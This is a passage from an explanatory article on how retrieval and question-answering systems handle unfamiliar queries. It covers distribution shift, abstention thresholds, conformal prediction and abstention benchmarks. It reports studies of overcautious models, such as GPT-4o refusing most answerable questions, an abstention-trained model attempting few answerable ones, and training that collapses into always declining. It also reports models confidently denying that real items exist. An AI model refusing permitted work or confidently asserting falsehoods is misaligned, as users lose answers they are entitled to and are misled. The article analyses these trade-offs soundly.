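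*WILDS*, from 2021, collects ten datasets in which the shift arose naturally. One tests a classifier of tissue samples on slides from a hospital that supplied no training data, and another tests a wildlife classifier on photos from cameras in new places. These shifts are more realistic than artificial ones, but they make it harder to tell which of several differences caused an error.

A model's accuracy on familiar data often predicts its accuracy on new data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) plotted one against the other for many models and found that the points fell close to a line. This held for variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and for the satellite and wildlife images in WILDS, across different model designs, amounts of training data and lengths of training. Accuracy was usually lower on the new data, but models that did better on familiar data usually did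 better on new data too.

A method can improve accuracy on shifted data just by making a model more accurate overall. To account for this, researchers measure *effective robustness*, which is how much a model's accuracy on shifted data exceeds what is typical for models with the same accuracy on familiar data. If other models with 80% accuracy on familiar data get about 65% on shifted data, a model that gets 80% and 70% has an effective robustness of 5 points. A model that gets 85% and 70% may just be better in general.

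Miller and colleagues found that the relationship between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on shifted data was weaker for some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 and for the WILDS tissue samples. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) identifies noisy data as another cause of exceptions. A company can use ordinary accuracy to narrow down a list of models, but it needs labelled examples from the new conditions to find out whether its own case is an exception. Every newer method that Dong and colleagues tested lost a lot of accuracy when they corrupted an input, for instance by adding wind noise to sound, or removed one type of input.

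### More data or more kinds of data

CLIP recognises drawings and paintings far better than earlier models trained on ImageNet photographs. It was trained on hundreds of millions of images from the web. Either it learned to generalise because that collection was so large, or the collection already contained drawings and paintings.

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) separated the two explanations. The researchers labelled 19,000 web images by hand and trained classifiers to tell natural photographs from "renditions" such as sketches and paintings. They used the classifiers to build a collection of 57 million images that was almost entirely photographs, then trained CLIP models from scratch on different collections of the same size.

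| 57 million training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million photographs replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

The collection stayed the same size, so the 23-point gain came from what it covered. Adding more photographs didn't make up for narrower coverage. At every collection size from 4 million to 57 million images, models trained only on photographs were about 40% as accurate on most sets of renditions as models trained on random web images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect this to hold for larger collections, but they couldn't test it.

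Training on more photographs did help in another way, by reducing the number of renditions a model needed to reach the same accuracy on renditions. These models had apparently learned features that were useful for drawings but needed some drawings to make use of them. Models trained on random web images, an estimated 8–14% of which were renditions, did almost as well as those trained on the collection with 13 million renditions.

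For the travel site, this suggests that a few thousand real voice requests would help more than another million typed queries. The large retrievers that did best on Wikipedia text fit the same pattern. Large-scale pretraining has mainly fixed failures on material that is unusual for a narrow system but common on the web. It has done less for material that is also rare on the web, such as a company's private product codes.

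### Writing several queries for each document

A search company often has plenty of documents but few examples of the queries people will use to find them. It can have a language model write the missing queries, usually one per document. *Complexity-Aware Training for OOD Generalization in Dense Retrieval* (Feng, Nishida and colleagues, 2026) tests whether writing several different queries per document helps a retriever handle unfamiliar queries.

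They had GPT-4o-mini write queries for MS MARCO documents in different forms, including questions about causes, comparisons and bare keywords. As a control, they also had it write queries that paraphrased one another. They trained retrievers on these queries and tested them on four collections of questions that require combining several facts. They measured a query's complexity by counting its distinct *content words*, which exclude common words such as "the". The table gives nDCG@10 for Contriever, a small dense retriever, after training on 8,000 documents.

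| Test collection | Content words per query | 1 query per document | 5 queries | 20 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelHopQA | 11.6 | 50.7 | 62.1 | 64.4 |
| MuSiQue | 8.6 | 37.0 | 35.7 | 32.8 |
| HotpotQA | 8.6 | 53.3 | 56.6 | 54.9 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 6.3 | 68.3 | 63.2 | 58.0 |

Feng and colleagues compared several varied queries with either a single query or paraphrases, making 14 comparisons on each collection across two retrievers. Varied queries did better in all 14 comparisons on NovelHopQA, which has the most complex questions, but in only one on 2WikiMultihopQA, which has the simplest. The researchers recommend the method for queries with more than ten content words and advise against it for those with fewer than seven.

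Little evidence supports those cutoffs, because only one collection is above ten content words and only one is below seven. HotpotQA and MuSiQue, the two in between, have almost the same number of content words, yet varied queries won 12 of 14 comparisons on HotpotQA and only about half on MuSiQue, so something besides length must matter. NovelHopQA also differs from the others in using long passages from novels.

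The benefit on NovelHopQA came from training the retriever on several different queries for each document. With one query per document, the retriever scored 50.3 when trained on varied queries and 54.3 when trained on paraphrase-style queries. With five, it scored 62.1 with varied queries and 52.3 with paraphrases. A retriever trained on only one query per passage can learn to match a character's name, whereas several different queries force it to use more of the text. The method also raised the NovelHopQA score of a small version of Qwen3 from 64.8 with paraphrases to 74.7.

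When Contriever was trained on 80,000 documents, its average score on BEIR, a broad retrieval benchmark, fell slightly, from 41.4 with one query per document to 40.8 with three. The method may help with long, involved requests, but there is no sign that it helps with a short query containing a rare name.

Feng's group also tried weighting human-written queries in proportion to their number of content words, so that complex queries counted more. This raised Contriever's BEIR average from 40.4 to 41.4 but lowered its score on web searches like those in its training data from 57.5 to 55.9. Results in other languages varied widely. A model trained on Korean improved from 56.5 to 62.7 on unfamiliar data, but one trained on French fell from 60.1 to 24.9, possibly because the list of French words to ignore included question words.

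## When a system should decline, fall back or hand over

However well a builder trains a system, it will be unable to answer some queries, like the visa question, and will probably get others wrong. The builder therefore needs a rule for when the system should answer and something to show users when it doesn't.

### The threshold for answering

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs $c$ points and silence earns 0. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns on average

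$$p - (1-p)\,c$$

This is positive only when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With $c = 3$, the system should answer only if it has more than a 75% chance of being right. A bad film suggestion costs little, so a recommender might use $c = 0.25$ and a threshold of 20%. Wrong advice about a visa could ruin a trip, so $c = 9$ and a threshold of 90% might suit it better. Kalai and colleagues start from the threshold $t$ and set the penalty at $t/(1-t)$, which is the same rule. (Their paper lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but the formula gives 3.)

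Declining often has some value. For example, a search engine that declines to answer can still show links. If the links are worth $v$ points, the threshold for answering rises to $(c+v)/(1+c)$. With $c = 3$ and $v = 0.4$, the threshold is 85%, so a builder with a good fallback should let the system decline more often.

The rule works only if the system's confidence is accurate. If a system reports 95% confidence on strange queries but gets only 40% of them right, its stated confidence implies an average of $0.95 - 0.05 \times 3 = 0.8$ points per query, but it actually averages $0.4 - 0.6 \times 3 = -1.4$. Raising the threshold to 90% changes nothing, since the system still reports 95%. If strange queries make up a tenth of the traffic and the system is right on 95% of the rest, it averages 0.58 points per query overall. Declining the strange ones would raise that to 0.72, but 0.58 is high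 enough that the builder may never investigate. The Apple model that Pandey and colleagues audited was an extreme case, because its stated confidence didn't separate right answers from wrong ones at all.

### Error against the share of queries answered

*Coverage* is the share of queries a system answers, and *selective risk* is the share of those answers that are wrong. Suppose a system answers ten questions, and when its answers are sorted from most to least confident, the sixth, ninth and tenth are wrong. If it had answered only the first five, its coverage would be 50% and its risk zero. Answering the first eight gives a risk of 12.5%, and answering all ten gives 30%. Plotting risk against coverage for every possible cutoff gives the *risk-coverage curve*. The curve depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged, but a rule to answer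 only when confidence is at least 75% would then reject every query.

In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) measured how many questions about a given passage a BERT model could answer at a set level of accuracy. Half the test questions came from the model's training source and half from another collection. With softmax probability as the confidence score, the model could answer 48% of questions while keeping 80% of its answers right. They then trained a small second model to predict mistakes from the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the five highest probabilities. This raised coverage to 54% when trained on familiar questions, and to 56% with questions from a third collection added. Ranking every correct answer above every wrong one would have allowed 75%. They also advise against declining every question an outlier detector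 flags, because models get many unfamiliar questions right.

A newer model had more serious problems when the questions changed. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained a selector to judge whether answers from Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter language model, were right. They trained the selector and calibrated its confidence on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and also tested it on NQ-Open, a set based on Natural Questions. The break-even column shows the error rate at which answering scores no better than declining to answer.

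| Questions | Confidence required | Share answered | Break-even error rate | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 65% | 41% | 35% | 16.2% |
| TriviaQA | 85% | 20.9% | 15% | 11.3% |
| NQ-Open | 65% | 14.7% | 35% | 45.7% |
| NQ-Open | 85% | 4.3% | 15% | 33.8% |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions with fewer errors than a simpler filter based on the original model's own confidence. On NQ-Open, it would have scored better by never answering. Some of its errors there were right answers that the automatic grader rejected because they were worded differently from the official ones. Correcting the grades for the responses that a person had checked raised the NQ-Open score to just below zero.

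### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

*Conformal prediction* outputs a set of labels instead of one, and guarantees how often the set contains the right label. For a classifier it works like this:

1. The builder takes $n$ labelled queries that the model didn't train on. For each, the score is one minus the probability that the model gave the right label.
2. The builder chooses an acceptable miss rate $\alpha$, sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, as the cutoff. With 99 queries and a miss rate of 10%, this is the 90th.
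3. For a new query, the system outputs every label whose probability is at least one minus the cutoff.

If the new query comes from the same source as the 99, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among them. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th lowest, and when it is, the set contains the right label. This holds even for a bad model, though its sets will be large.

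Suppose the travel site's cutoff is 0.85, so the classifier outputs every label whose probability is at least 15%. It gives "Flight and hotel deals in Osaka" 73% for flights and 27% for hotels, so the query gets both labels, and the site can ask the customer or pass the query to a person. The visa question gets only "flights", at 94%. The guarantee can't cover this question, because none of the three labels is right.

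*Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) points out that the guarantee is also an average over queries and calibration sets, not a guarantee for each query. The prediction sets could contain the right label for 92% of typed queries and only 52% of voice requests. If voice requests are 5% of traffic, average coverage is 90%. If they grow to half the traffic, it falls to 72% with no change to the model. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses a similar two-group example to explain why covariate shift breaks the method: when the calibration data contain too many easy cases, the cutoff is too low.

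*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) corrects this by weighting the calibration scores by importance. The new query also gets a weight, which the method assigns to an infinitely high score. Suppose the calibration set has 99 typed queries with weights of about 1, and a voice request arrives with a weight of 20. The request holds 20/119, or 17%, of the total weight. Since that exceeds the 10% allowed for misses, the cutoff becomes infinite and the set contains all three labels, which gives the site a reason to hand the request to a person.

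This guarantee is exact only when the builder knows the weights. *KMM-CP* (2026) notes that it also requires the inputs in use to fall within the range of the calibration data. Other methods allow for unknown kinds of shift, but *JAWS* (2022) explains that their guarantee is generally weaker.

For written answers, a conformal method can limit the share of all queries that get a wrong answer. Terven's group points out that this differs from the error rate among the answers given. A system that answers 20% of queries and gets half of those wrong gives a wrong answer to 10% of all queries. It would meet a 10% limit, but users couldn't trust its answers.

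### Do language models decline when they should?

Some questions have no definite answer, such as how much medicine to give a dog that needs 5 mg per kilogram when the dog's weight isn't given. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on over 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets. The questions covered six situations: missing details, unclear intent, false premises, matters of opinion, outdated knowledge and answers nobody knows. Responses counted as abstentions if they declined, expressed uncertainty or pointed out the problem.

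Results ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a medical set. Increasing the size of Llama from 8 to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference. Two reasoning models, which write out their working before answering, abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. They often expressed uncertainty in their working but still gave a definite answer. A system prompt describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model.

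Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, tested how models respond when the supplied documents are flawed. They started with answerable questions and used 176 kinds of edit to introduce problems such as contradictions or missing facts. A model had to answer when the flaw was minor and refuse, with the right reason, when it was serious. The best of more than 30 models refused correctly in 73.0% of cases with one document and 47.4% with several. Some of the failures were refusals that gave the wrong reason. GPT-4o failed to refuse in only 4.3% of the cases where it should have, but it also refused over 60% of answerable questions. Those questions deliberately contained small flaws, so the rate for ordinary questions is probably lower. Extra reasoning improved Claude 4 Sonnet's refusal accuracy by less than one percentage point.

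The models in both benchmarks are now old, but later work on small open models found the same problem with reasoning. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models abstained less reliably than people. The models needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning to identify the missing information, but they kept reasoning afterwards. Training that penalised the extra reasoning improved abstention by 14.7% on average and made the reasoning 44% shorter.

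This suggests that much of the failure comes from the model not acting on what it has already worked out, and a result from November supports that. In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) tested Qwen3-4B on questions in mathematics, history and science. It abstained on 47.0% of the unanswerable ones. Adding two sentences that told it to abstain when a question lacked the necessary information raised this to 74.8%. They then trained the model to imitate, without the instruction, the outputs it would give with it. After ten training steps on a single example, a payphone problem that leaves out the initial price per minute, the model abstained on 86.1% of unanswerable questions. Training on two other examples barely helped.

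Missing numbers are easier to spot than missing knowledge. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on questions about features added to Minecraft after March 2025, with a search index of older pages. The right response was to admit not having the information. On average, the models did this 17.1% of the time without search and 56.4% with one search. The rate fell to 46.4% when they could request up to two more searches, while accuracy on answerable questions barely changed. More searching can turn up passages that look relevant enough to answer from, such as a page about a similar creature. Neither larger nor newer models did reliably better.

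Many models instead denied that the new item existed. Asked about copper horse armour, one replied that the armour wasn't a recognised item and so gave no protection. Such a denial would have been right for the invented concepts that Jung and Gonen tested. A model can't always tell an invented name from the name of a new item, so "I can't find this" is safer than "this doesn't exist".

Developers can also reward declining during training. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, gave 1 point for success, 0 for an error and something in between for a fallback. Ordinary reinforcement learning sometimes produced a model that always declined. Once a model almost never attempts a task, it rarely succeeds by chance, so training has little to reinforce. Their method instead maximises

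$$(1-c)\log p_S + c\,\log(1-p_E)$$

where $p_S$ and $p_E$ are the probabilities of success and error, and $c$ here is the reward for a fallback. The first logarithm falls without limit as success becomes rare, which keeps pushing the model to try. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, the most cautious setting cut errors from 79.1% to 8.9% and successes by only 3.1 points. It must therefore have declined at least 73% of the problems. The user chooses the level of caution in the prompt, which is useful because a model trained with one fixed penalty can't adapt to different needs, as *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes.

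### What to show instead of an answer

A search engine that finds nothing suitable can show an empty page. This works well on a company's help pages, where the customer can then rephrase the question or call. Dense retrieval needs a similarity cutoff to return no results. The builder can have people mark which past queries had a good match, then choose the cutoff that scores best under the answering rule.

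Below the cutoff, the engine can try lexical search before giving up. This is sensible for product codes and rare names, where one exact match is strong evidence, but it is a poor choice for the visa question because the page about refused refunds shares two of the question's less common words. The builder could require a match on the query's rarest word, but a search for a misspelled name would then return nothing.

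A search engine can also show links without a written answer. Google shows AI Overviews when its systems determine that generated text would be especially helpful, according to the company's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*. When Google can't generate one, it sometimes shows a *featured snippet*, a passage quoted from a web page, as Google search executive Rajan Patel confirmed in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Falls Back To Featured Snippets When AI Overviews Don't Generate* (2026). Patel admitted that the display could be clearer, because the snippet can look like an AI Overview. Quoting a page prevents the system from inventing sentences, but the page itself can still be satire.

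Google also generates text when there is nothing to summarise. In October 2026, Schwartz searched for a made-up string that matched no pages. Google showed its usual drawing for an empty result and an AI Overview with text suggesting that the message might be "a typo or random keyboard input" and an offer to help. Schwartz doesn't think this is new and sees it as part of Google's aim to answer every query. He says it is sometimes better to admit not knowing.

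The message is a fairly good way to decline. It doesn't invent a meaning, as the AI Overview did for the badger proverb, and it gives the user a plausible reason for the empty page. But it also implies that the user made a mistake, which may be wrong, because a new product code or an unfamiliar surname can look just like random typing. "No pages match this" would be true whether or not the user had made a mistake.

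Some queries should go to a person. The travel site's staff could explain that it doesn't handle visas and tell the customer where to ask. But staff time is limited, so handing over makes most sense where a wrong answer would do serious harm.

### The cost of refusing answerable queries

Suppose 2% of 10,000 queries have no good answer, and a cutoff stops 80% of those, or 160. It also stops 3% of the other 9,800, or 294, which the system would have answered correctly 95% of the time. If a wrong answer costs 3 points, the cutoff saves 480 points and gives up about 235. If a wrong answer costs only 1 point, it saves 160 and gives up about 265, so the company would be better off without it. (The real loss is probably smaller, since queries near a cutoff tend to be harder than average.)

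Benchmarks can make caution look more useful than it would be in practice, because so many of their questions are unanswerable. More than half were in Li and Gu's test. Compared with the two-sentence instruction, training on the payphone problem raised correct abstentions by 11.3 points but lowered accuracy on answerable questions from 90.3% to 87.1%. If a wrong answer loses 3 points and every failure except a needless refusal counts as a wrong answer, the trained model scores higher only when more than about 13% of questions are unanswerable. A search engine that gets a smaller share of unanswerable questions should use the instruction instead.

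Models trained specifically to abstain can do so much more often. In the Minecraft test, one such model, Trust-Align 3B, correctly abstained on 89.3% of unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the model it was built from. But it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. Other models reached similar trade-offs without special training, so the training had mostly made the model more cautious, rather than better at telling which questions it could answer.

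### Finding failures after launch

A random sample of queries contains few rare ones, so an operator should sample them separately. Suppose queries seen only once in the past month make up 20% of traffic. Reviewers could check 500 of those and 500 others. If they find error rates of 18% and 4%, the overall rate is $0.2 \times 18 + 0.8 \times 4 = 6.8\%$. The standard error for the rare queries is 1.7 percentage points. It would be 2.7 with a random sample of 1,000 queries, which would include only about 200 rare ones. Reviewers should also check some of the queries the system declined, to find needless refusals.

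Users provide evidence that is easier to collect when they *reformulate*, meaning they soon search again in different words. If people who type "hotels in georgia" often follow it with "hotels in tbilisi", the first results page probably didn't show what they wanted. A single rare query has too few users to show a pattern, but the operator can group similar queries by their embeddings and compare the groups. Clicks can help in the same way. According to the marketing agency Stan Ventures, when users repeatedly skip an AI Overview, Google takes that into account in deciding whether to show one for similar questions.

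The most harmful errors may not show up in these records. Someone who believes a false answer has no reason to search again, so a confident mistake can look like a success. Only reviewers who check the answer against other sources will catch the mistake.

Operators can also test for *drift*, a change in the queries over time. A simple method is to track the share of queries that fall below the similarity cutoff. If that share is usually 3%, it should normally stay within about 0.3 percentage points of that on a day with 10,000 queries, so a jump to 4% is unlikely to be chance. A more general method is to train a classifier to distinguish this week's queries from last month's. If its AUROC on held-out queries is near 0.5, it has found no difference. With millions of queries, even a harmless change, such as one caused by a public holiday, will be clearly detectable, so someone has to read examples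 before deciding that anything is wrong.

Neither test detects a change in which answers are correct, like the one Instacart faced in 2020, so the operator also needs a steady supply of up-to-date correct answers. It also helps to keep a fixed list of awkward queries with known good responses and run it after every update. The list should include invented proverbs, real but obscure names, and words like "disregard". Each query should run several times, because that fault was intermittent.
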